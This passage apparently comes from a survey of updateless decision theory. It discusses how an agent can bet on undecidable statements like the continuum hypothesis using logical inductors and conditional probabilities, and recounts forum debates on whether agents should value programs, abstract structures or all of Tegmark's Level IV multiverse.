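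Someone might also doubt that CH has a truth value because the sets it is about may not exist. *The Price of Mathematical Scepticism* (2021) distinguishes this doubt from the idea that there are several equally good versions of those sets. The doubt affects the bet because the credences in CH and its negation need not add up to 1. Suppose the agent gives 0.4 to CH being true, 0.3 to its being false and 0.3 to there being no fact. If action 1 yields nothing when there is no fact, it is worth 400, and the agent takes action 2. If it yields 500 in that case, it is worth 550, and the agent takes action 1. The axioms for U can't specify which value applies, because ZFC proves "CH or not CH" and so excludes a third case.

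### The mathematical intuition module

Ordinary probability theory does not supply p. One of its laws is that a statement is at least as probable as any statement that implies it. Every theorem follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so an agent that obeyed this law would be certain of every theorem, including all the digits of π. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem to I. J. Good in 1950. For an independent statement like CH, the law does not force certainty, but it allows any p from 0 to 1.

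Dai's agent got its probabilities from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which Dai did not specify. *Towards a New Decision Theory* treats even the rule of maximising expected utility as a placeholder until someone finds the right way to handle mathematical uncertainty. Nothing constrains the subroutine's probabilities, so they can justify either action. The agent takes action 1 if the subroutine returns 0.51 for CH, but action 2 if it returns 0.49.

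A 2012 model of UDT replaced the subroutine with a definite prior over statements of PA. In this model, a "logical world" is any assignment of true or false to every sentence up to some enormous length. The agent goes through a far larger number of theorems, discards every world that contradicts any of them, and gives the remaining worlds equal probability. If some policy has probability 0, the agent adopts it immediately, which is the chicken rule again. Otherwise it calculates each policy's expected utility over the worlds in which it adopts that policy, and picks the policy with the highest.

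This version of the chicken rule works because there are only finitely many worlds. One world labels every sentence correctly, and if PA is sound, the agent never discards it. If the agent adopted a policy to which it had assigned probability 0, it would adopt that policy in the correct world too, so the probability could not have been 0. Every policy therefore has some worlds the agent can use to calculate its utility. The limit on theorems is necessary because PA can eventually prove which policy the agent adopts, and that proof would eliminate the worlds in which it adopts any other policy.

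The weakness of the model is that equal probabilities depend on which sentences are on the list. This is easy to see if we apply the method to CH, with ZFC in place of PA:

- If the list contains only CH, there are two worlds, so p = 1/2 and the two actions tie.
- Now add the generalised continuum hypothesis, which extends CH to all infinite sets. It implies CH, but ZFC does not settle it even if CH is true. Three worlds remain, and CH is true in two of them. Action 1 is worth about 667, so the agent takes it.
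- Add instead the sentence "there is exactly one size of set between the whole numbers and the real numbers", which implies that CH is false. CH is then true in only one world out of three. Action 1 is worth about 333, and the agent takes action 2.

The full list contains sentences of both kinds, so p depends on which of them are short enough to be included. The model's author was unsure whether the prior was useful and didn't know whether its probabilities would converge as the permitted sentence length grew.

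### A market in mathematical statements

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a statement φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if φ is false, and its price on day n is ℙₙ(φ). Each day, a slow theorem prover proves more theorems, and traders, which are reasonably fast programs, buy and sell shares at the current prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay limited while its possible profits grow without limit. For example, if a share in "1 + 1 = 2" always cost 50 cents, a trader could buy one every day and gain 50 cents on each once the theorem prover had proved the statement.

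A logical inductor is a market that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that computes a logical inductor's prices for any theory whose axioms a program can list, including ZFC.

Traders can correct prices without knowing which statements are true. Suppose a share in CH costs 20 cents and a share in "not CH" costs 30 cents. A trader who buys one of each pays 50 cents for a pair that is worth $1 in every case. The prices must therefore approach a total of $1, even though no theorem will ever show which share pays.

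If a statement has a proof, the inductor's price for it approaches $1. If a program can quickly write down an endless series of theorems, the inductor learns the pattern and eventually prices each new theorem near $1 on the day it appears, however long its proof. Where there is no usable pattern, prices match frequencies. If no fast method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the n-th digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents as n grows. An agent choosing between a certain 500 and a bet that pays 1,000 if some very distant digit is a 7 would value the bet at about 100 and take the 500.

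The price of an independent statement such as CH approaches a limit strictly between $0 and $1. If it approached $0, a trader with $1 could buy one share in CH when the price fell below 50 cents, another when it fell below 25 cents, and so on, collecting any number of shares for less than $1 in total. The theorem prover never refutes CH, so those shares might all pay, and the trader's possible profit would be unbounded. By the same argument applied to "not CH", the price of CH can't approach $1 either.

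In the limit, the prices form a probability distribution over the completions of the theory. A completion adds statements to the theory, without introducing a contradiction, until every statement is provable or refutable. So p is the total probability of the completions of ZFC that contain CH, and p has a clear meaning even if CH has no determinate truth value.

The definition doesn't determine whether p is above or below one half, though. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that simpler statements stay further from 0 and 1, but the bounds include an unknown constant and allow limits on either side of one half. The definition also doesn't restrict the price on the day the agent must act. Someone could set every price on day 23 to 0, and the market would still be a logical inductor, because the definition concerns only long-run behavior.

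A logical inductor also remains uncertain about some statements that most mathematicians believe. An inductor for ZFC learns that no contradiction has a proof of up to a billion symbols, or any other length that a program can compute. But its price for "ZFC is consistent" never approaches $1, because that statement is independent of ZFC. The agent can fix this by adding the statement as an axiom. For each sentence φ, it divides the price of "φ and the axiom" by the price of the axiom, and these conditional prices form a logical inductor for the stronger theory.

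### The expected value of an undecided outcome

To turn these prices into expected utilities, Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable as a formula that provably picks out exactly one number. S need not prove which number it is. For a variable X between 0 and 1, the expected value with precision k is

$$\mathbb{E}_k(X)=\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac1k\,\mathbb{P}\!\left(X>\tfrac ik\right).$$

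In the bet on CH, dividing the payoffs by 1,000 gives X₁, which is 1 if CH is true and 0 otherwise, and X₂, which is 1/2. With k = 10, the formula uses the prices of ten statements about X₁, from "X₁ > 0" to "X₁ > 0.9". Each is equivalent to CH, so once the market has priced them all at p, the formula gives p. For X₂, the first five statements are true and the other five are false, so the formula gives 0.5. At the lower precision of k = 3, it gives 2/3 for X₂, and an agent with p = 0.6 would wrongly prefer action 2. The inductor uses k = n on day n so that this error shrinks over time.

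The formula above always stays between 0 and 1. Multiplying each possible value by its probability and adding up the results might seem simpler, but the total could exceed the largest possible value early in the process, when the market may give high probabilities to several values at once.

As n grows, the expected value approaches the average of X over all completions of the theory. For action 1, the lower-bound rule uses only the completions where CH is false, but this average also gives weight to those where CH is true.

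### True conditionals that mislead the agent

In this calculation, X₁ and X₂ already separate the payoffs of the two actions. An agent that has only the definition of U must work out what U would be under each action, and its probabilities can mislead it even if they favour only true statements. In the example from the comments under *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, where action 1 pays 1,000 and action 2 pays 5, the module gives 99% to both of these statements:

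$$A=1\Rightarrow U=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad A=2\Rightarrow U=5.$$

Suppose that for each action the remaining 1% goes to the other small payoff. The agent then calculates 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04 for action 1 and 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96 for action 2. It takes action 2, and both statements are true. (If the 1% for action 1 went to the payoff of 1,000, the total would be 10.99 and the agent would choose correctly.)

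One commenter replied that a mathematical intuition module could be completely truthful and still "evil", because a true statement may not be provable. Another commenter concluded that the idea could not work, because a guarantee would require assumptions that real mathematical intuition doesn't satisfy.

Part of the trouble is that the sum adds the probabilities for different payoffs as though only one of the statements about action 1 could be true. But if the agent takes action 2, then A = 1 ⇒ U = u is true for every u. Conditional probabilities avoid this mistake. Suppose the agent assigns 1% probability to taking action 1 and is certain that action 1 pays 1,000. Then A = 1 ⇒ U = 1 has probability 99%, because it is true whenever the agent takes action 2. But the probability of U = 1,000 *given* A = 1 is 100%. An agent that uses conditional probabilities takes action 1.

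A logical inductor can also supply the conditional probabilities that the 2012 model uses, but they may be unreliable for an action that the agent almost certainly won't take. If the agent is a program that returns 2, the theorem prover eventually refutes A = 1, so the price of that statement approaches 0. Garrabrant and colleagues have not proved that conditional prices stay sensible as this happens, which is the problem of counterpossibles again. They expect a logical inductor to assign reasonable probabilities in such cases long before a proof is found, but they can't guarantee it.

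When the price of A = 1 is exactly 0, the definition of conditional probability used here sets every probability given A = 1 to 1. The expectation formula then gives action 1 the highest possible utility, so the agent takes it, which happens to work like the chicken rule. A price of 0.0001 gives no such protection, because tiny errors in the market can then change the conditional probabilities completely.

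### Probabilistic updateless agents since 2025

UDT also raises the question of whether an agent should use its earlier probabilities or its current ones. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging, a distant digit of π replaces the coin, with even for heads and odd for tails. Before calculating the digit, the agent would like to commit to paying. Once it has proved that the digit is even, it knows that the $10,000 was never possible. Slepnev asked in 2012 whether logical probabilities should be updateless too. According to *Naturalistic Logical Updates*, a 2013 workshop led to an algorithm called UDT 1.5. The post proposes a different prior for it.

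In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) take a UDT agent's probabilities as given and ask whether it would ever want to rewrite itself. They assume its utility depends only on what it does, not on how it decides. Then for every policy that includes rewriting, there is an equally good one that doesn't. For example, a robot could pretend to resolder its circuits and afterwards do whatever the new circuits would have made it do. So UDT1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

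This is harder to prove for the original UDT, which chooses each action separately. The proof assumes that the agent knows how good its later choice will be without knowing what it will choose. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before finding it, and consider the assumption rather strong.

One proposal is to use logical induction to supply the probabilities, but a UDT agent acts on its earliest beliefs, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. In the bet on CH, the action would then depend on an arbitrary number. Updating on later prices would avoid this, but could also undo commitments that the agent had good reason to make.

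Demski and colleagues illustrate the behavior they want with a counterfactual mugging that uses a biased coin, a price of $10 and a reward of $100. The agent first sees practice flips, from which it can estimate the bias. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after those particular flips, the agent should pay if it estimates the probability of heads to be below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the practice flips the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the flips it saw and pay. The agent should therefore update on exactly the information that the predictor takes into account. Nobody has yet found conditions that make an agent treat its own calculations this way.

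A UDT agent also needs to plan for everything it might observe, and for an agent that learns by thinking, an observation includes its entire set of beliefs. But on any day, a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many statements, and a statement listing all those prices is longer than any of them, so it has no price yet. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian Logical Induction extends the prices to such long statements. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would make UDT work in this setting. One is that the expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values. An earlier attempt by Demski and Martín Soto, in 2023, produced a version of UDT that they describe as not very good.

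They prefer the term "computational uncertainty" to "logical uncertainty". It suits the digits of π, but not CH, which no computation can settle.

*Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents logical uncertainty as a problem and logical induction as one answer to it. Its example is FairBot, a program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. With a limited proof search, FairBot either finds the proof or doesn't, and it can't act on a high probability that its opponent will cooperate.

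*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) starts from prediction instead of proof. Its agent assigns probabilities to whole universes, each describing both the agent and its surroundings. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and chooses the action that, treated as evidence, leads it to expect the best outcome. It cooperates with an identical copy in a prisoner's dilemma because its own cooperation is evidence that the copy will cooperate.

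If the true universe is among those an agent considers, the agent's predictions converge to the truth. This is hard to arrange when agents predict one another, because each must consider universes that contain the others' reasoning. Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Their agents can therefore predict each other consistently, but an ordinary program would have to do the oracle's computation itself in limited time.

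A credence in CH doesn't help such an agent predict what programs will do, because Cohen's method changes the truth of CH without changing what any program prints. For the agent to see the 1,000, something in its universe has to decide whether to pay, perhaps a committee that waits for set theorists to agree on a new axiom. The agent can learn to predict the committee. But if U depends on CH itself, no observation will show the agent whether action 1 was the better choice.

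## Deciding which mathematical structures are worth caring about

Only an agent that cares whether the continuum hypothesis is true has any reason to bet on it. Nesov's construction lets an agent care about anything that axioms can describe, but it doesn't determine whether the agent should value infinite sets, only the runs of programs, or only the physical universe around it.

### Programs only

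Dai's agent cares about how programs run. Nesov remarked in 2010 that he had assumed any preference could take this form, and that Dai seemed to have long assumed the same. An agent that is a program can only carry out some strategy, so its preferences matter in practice only through how they rank strategies. For any strategy, some world program makes it the best one, such as a program that returns 1 if the agent follows that strategy and 0 otherwise.

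Another reason to stop at programs comes from the philosophy of mathematics. Clarke-Doane (2024), in *Replies to Carroll, Horwich and McGrath*, defends the view that there is one structure of whole numbers but many variations on other structures. On this view, whether a program halts always has a definite answer, because it is a question about whole numbers, while the continuum hypothesis is true or false only relative to a particular universe of sets. An agent that cared only about programs would never have to choose among those universes.

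But fixing the form of a preference in advance can exclude things that people value. Dai gives an example in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, a later post in which he doubts whether UDT is on the right track. Someone may care more about themselves than about an identical copy elsewhere. A utility function over the runs of whole programs cannot specify which copy is "me", so UDT in effect assumes that the agent has no such preference.

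### Preferences stated as theories

By July 2010, three months before the post on axiomatic outcomes, Nesov had given up the restriction to programs. His reason, which he gave in the comments under *A proposal for a cryogenic grave for cryonics*, was that an agent can care about and control structures that have nothing to do with the real world, even ones that don't contain the agent.

Another commenter doubted that this was control in the usual sense. Whether a person has an odd number of eyes open is a function of what the person does, but the commenter would not say that the person controls the function, only that they would control a lamp that lit up whenever the number was odd. Someone else replied that the oddness is hardly more abstract than the fact that an eye is open, or that a lamp is on. Nesov answered that decision theory needs a notion of control only to set out the consequences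 of each action, so that the agent can rank them by preference, and that control therefore has to extend to abstractions if the agent has preferences about them.

The commenter predicted that preferences about abstractions, especially infinite ones, would "end in tears" because they would add every problem in the philosophy of mathematics to the problems of ethics. The agent would have to deal with Gödel's theorems and with large cardinal axioms, which assert that certain enormous infinite sets exist. Nesov agreed that this was scary. He had hoped to avoid it by somehow limiting preference to programs, but he had ended up back at the harder problem. He still expected that somebody would eventually find a simpler approach without set theory.

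Nesov's difficulty was that a preference stated as a theory may have no usable equivalent in terms of programs. Suppose that in the bet on the continuum hypothesis (CH), action 2 pays nothing. If CH is true, the bet is equivalent to a world program that returns 1,000 for action 1, and if CH is false, to one that always returns 0. Somebody would have to settle CH to know which program to write, and if CH has no truth value, neither program is right. Nesov concluded that the agent must extract information from such a theory while deciding, and that nobody can finish this work when stating the preference.

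A defender of Dai could put the condition "if CH is true" into the utility function and leave the programs unchanged. This works formally, but the utility function then contains the set theory that the restriction was supposed to exclude.

The commenter also pointed out that nobody has a standard way of weighting all mathematical structures, or even a clean definition of "all". Nesov replied that logic lets an agent reason about whole classes of structures without listing them, and that any weights are part of the agent's preference, which need not be standard.

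That is a good answer for an agent whose preference is written down, but nobody has written down what humans value. The commenter argued that evolution shaped human decision-making around one obvious reality, so there may be no single right way to extend it to every structure. People might end up with many conflicting decision theories, and small changes in wording could change how they acted. Nesov answered that people can think about much more than the physical world, and that evolution is unlikely to have confined their values to it exactly. This explains why human values might reach beyond physics, but not how those values could determine whether the even lamps or the odd lamps make a better outcome.

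### Only the real world

Drawing on mangled worlds, a version of quantum mechanics, the same commenter thought it plausible that the right theory was something like UDT with an added notion of which worlds are real. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of the universe, and each branch has a size, called its measure. In mangled worlds, larger branches destroy those whose measure falls too low.

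An agent that weights branches by a very different formula from the physical one will steer towards branches that don't survive, and soon its decisions won't have the effects it intended in any branch. Physics therefore seems to determine which weights an agent should use. Nesov replied, "So what?" He said that not everyone cares about this world, and that an agent can influence a world without existing in it.

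The argument shows that agents with the wrong weights disappear from the physical world, but this gives an agent a reason to change its weights only if it wants to survive there, or needs to in order to get something else it wants. The commenter granted that caring about what exists is arbitrary, just as devoting one's life to improving Tolkien's Middle-earth would be. The reply was that people do care very slightly about Middle-earth, although it doesn't exist.

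### A utility function for every universe

*Parallel Universes* (Tegmark, 2003) arranges theories of parallel universes into four levels, each more varied than the last. Level IV contains every mathematical structure. Tegmark also holds that physical and mathematical existence are the same thing, as Aaronson puts it in *This review of Max Tegmark’s book also occurs infinitely often*. In early 2015, Vanessa Kosoy, then posting as Squark, worked out what a utility function over all of Level IV might look like.

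Since "all mathematical structures" is hard to define, Squark replaced each universe with an endless string x of 0s and 1s, and claimed that such strings can encode any imaginable reality. Some structures are too large to encode, but an agent perceives only finitely many bits in a finite time, so Squark thought it could safely ignore them. Each set of strings has a weight μ, the Solomonoff measure, which extends the universal prior to endless strings. If U is a bounded utility function, the average over all universes is

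$$\int U(x)\,d\mu(x).$$

The agent's action can affect this average in the same way it can affect the universal prior. The agent is uncertain about the effect, so for each action it estimates the average given that agent() returns that action.

Squark's example is an agent that wants gliders. These are small patterns that travel across the grid in the Game of Life, a mathematical toy universe in which each cell is on or off and a fixed rule updates all the cells at every step. An agent that lives in this universe can simply count gliders. To give it preferences over every universe, Squark fixes a code that turns each string into a history of the grid, including histories that break the rule. The utility then amounts to

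$$U(x)=\sum_t \beta^t\,(g_t-\alpha v_t),$$

where gₜ is the number of gliders at time t among cells that obey the rule, and vₜ is the number of cells that break it. The constant α sets the penalty for each violation, and β, which is between 0 and 1, makes later times count for less. If α is 2, a moment with five gliders and one violation counts as 3 before the discount.

One reader asked how this formula could account for a Game of Life running on somebody's computer. Squark answered that the formula already includes such games, without any need to search for them. If one program prints a description of our universe, and a second, short program extracts the game's cells from that description, the two together make a program that prints the game's history. This combined program contributes to the average, so the agent has a reason to create gliders on real computers.

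The result depends on the code used to turn strings into histories. If translating between two codes takes a program of K bits, switching codes can change the weights by a factor of up to about 2ᴷ. In prediction, such a factor adds at most about K mistakes, because evidence eventually outweighs it. A reader objected that evidence can't correct a utility in this way, and that someone could choose a code that made the agent follow almost any simple rule of behaviour.

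Squark conceded that the code matters, but replied that forcing a silly action this way takes about as much complexity as forcing it through the choice of the universal machine that runs the programs in μ. The problem remains, because somebody has to choose the machine too. Squark accepted that this choice is as arbitrary as the utility function. This agrees with Nesov's view that weights are part of preference.

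Dai doubted that these weights measure how much an agent should care, because they favour places that are easy to specify. In a universe that lasts forever, the moment exactly 10^1,000,000 seconds after the beginning would count for far more than a typical moment about as late, because its date can be written so briefly. Squark thought this acceptable, since easily specified moments also come up more often as the beginnings of other universes. Dai suggested that the weights might only limit how much a being of finite complexity can care about each part of a universe.

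An agent with preferences over every universe can still use physics. Squark (2015), in *The Role of Physics in UDT*, considers an agent whose observations support some physical theory. The agent calculates its expected utility in universes that obey the theory and treats the contribution of all others as a constant. This fails as stated, because the theory and the utility function may encode the same events differently. Squark therefore sums the results over many translation programs that need little computation, giving less weight to longer programs.

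After this simplification, the agent behaves much like one that cares only about the physical universe. But treating the other universes as a constant is justified only if what happens in them does not depend on the agent's choice. Nesov's agent can't assume that, because its main task is to find such dependences.

### An alien halting oracle

Dai's larger objection was that the Solomonoff measure leaves out universes that no program computes. Giving the universal machine a halting oracle would include some of them, but Dai didn't know how to include every mathematical structure. Squark answered that a computable agent can ignore uncomputable universes, and imagined finding an alien artefact that seems to be a halting oracle.

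We give the artefact a program, and it outputs 1 for "halts" or 0 for "never halts". We then look for a ZFC proof that settles the question. Suppose the artefact agrees with every proof we find. It might be a halting oracle, but Squark prefers the hypothesis that it gives the right answer whenever ZFC has a proof. A machine that searched for proofs would explain the same evidence without anything uncomputable.

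Dai proposed a harder case, in which the artefact always answers within a fixed time, never contradicts itself or ZFC, and gives sensible answers even when ZFC does not settle the question. Squark would conclude that the artefact uses a stronger theory than ZFC. Dai pointed out that any such theory leaves some programs undecided, while the artefact always answers, so with enough time we could rule out every simple theory.

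Squark then changed the argument and appealed to a theorem. Let x be an endless sequence of answers. Suppose a program reads the artefact's answers one at a time and keeps revising the probability that they follow x. Suppose also that this probability approaches 1 if they do follow x, and 0 if they follow any other sequence. Then x is computable. Squark left out the proof, but it is short:

1. If the answers follow x, the probability stays above one half from some step N onwards.
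2. If they follow any other sequence, the probability drops below one half at some step after N, when the program has read only finitely many answers.
3. To find the first answer in x, try the test on all sequences that begin with 0 and on all that begin with 1. One of these groups doesn't contain x, so every sequence in it fails. There are only two possible answers at each place, so the whole group fails within some finite number of steps. The first answer in x is the one that begins the other group.
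4. The same method gives the second answer, the third and so on, so a program can print x.

A halting oracle's answers are not computable, so no test of this kind can confirm that the artefact is one, however long the agent experiments. The theorem is correct, but Squark's conclusion that only computable objects fundamentally exist goes well beyond it. Dai thought it unwise to build that assumption into an AI that might be unable to reason its way out of it if it were wrong.

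Dai also asked how an AI could decide whether to look for a fast algorithm without assigning a probability to the search ever succeeding. Squark replied that it only matters whether the search succeeds soon enough to be worthwhile. This answer relies on a further condition on U, upper semicontinuity. If a sequence of histories agrees with a limiting history for longer and longer, the utility of the limit must be at least as high as the value that their utilities approach. "Press the button eventually" breaks this condition, because pressing the button has utility 1 however late it happens, but the limit of ever later presses is never pressing it, which has utility 0. The condition does allow a bonus for living forever. For example, a life of T years could have utility 1 − e⁻ᵀ and an endless life utility 2.

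The artefact argument is about what an agent should believe, and an agent in a computable universe can still care about something uncomputable. Let Ωₙ be the n-th binary digit of Chaitin's constant, and let xₙ be the n-th digit of the string that encodes the universe. Define

$$U(x)=\sum_{n\,:\,x_n=\Omega_n}2^{-n}.$$

The agent gains 2⁻ⁿ for each digit n that matches. This utility is bounded and continuous, so it satisfies Squark's conditions, but no program can compute it. An agent that controls one early digit may be able to prove which value matches. If its theory proves nothing about the digit it controls, one value is still better than the other.

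Squark regards uncomputable objects as imaginary structures that arise when we manipulate symbols, and so might tell this agent to aim instead for the digits that ZFC proves. The two goals agree wherever ZFC proves a digit. Where it doesn't, an agent with the substitute goal is indifferent, while the original agent has reason to consult the alien artefact, whose answers may still be right. The argument about testing gives no reason to prefer the substitute goal.

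### Does the mathematical multiverse exist?

In 2025 a critic of UDT, who was writing a doctorate on algorithmic information theory (the study of how short a program can produce a given result), questioned whether agents should care about Level IV at all. He saw no direct reason to think it exists. In his view, agents imagine many computable universes because this helps them predict the real one, and it is a mistake to treat the imagined ones as real.

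The critic also doubted that any practical agent could form preferences over such a multiverse, and expected agents that did to lose out to agents that cared only about our universe. That doubt is somewhat persuasive when an agent has to weigh all structures at once, but less so for a single infinite outcome such as the lamps, where the proofs took a few lines. The prediction about competition resembles the argument from mangled worlds. It may help us work out which agents to expect or worry about, but an agent's values aren't mistaken just because rivals with other values gain more power.

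Dai defended Level IV by arguing that a complete collection can be simpler than its members. For instance, a short program can print every possible book of a million letters, but a program that prints one particular book usually has to contain most of that book's text. Similarly, a short program can run all other programs in turn, so the hypothesis that every universe exists may be simpler than the hypothesis that only ours does.

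The critic replied that we would still need to specify where we are in the collection. The address of one book in the collection is about as long as the book itself, so nothing is saved overall. He also thought it circular to call the collection simple because a universal machine can generate it easily, when the question is whether reality works like such a machine. Dai answered that infinite collections are simple by almost any measure of simplicity that doesn't penalise size.

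Dai thought that nobody, not even a superintelligence, could rule out hypotheses as short and consistent as "the universe is a machine that runs every program", so any agent would have to give them some weight. The critic put the probability of some such multiverse at about a third, but expected a superintelligence to find that taking the idea seriously was a mistake. He noted that physicists have no complete theory of our universe, and that we don't know whether a program could simulate it. Dai saw nothing in nature that looked uncomputable, but the critic replied that random events with an uncomputable distribution might look to us like ordinary coin flips. By the end, the critic said the discussion had begun to shift his intuitions slightly towards Dai's view.

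Even if Level IV exists, that alone gives an agent no reason to prefer one action to another, because Level IV contains both a row with every lamp lit and a row with only the even lamps lit, whichever action the agent takes. An agent that cares about Level IV needs some way for its action to make a difference. Squark weights the universes, so an action can shift weight from one string to another. In *Ambient decision theory*, the action affects which structure a fixed definition picks out. An agent that wants the lamps in its definition to be lit can therefore rank its two actions without deciding whether either row of lamps exists.
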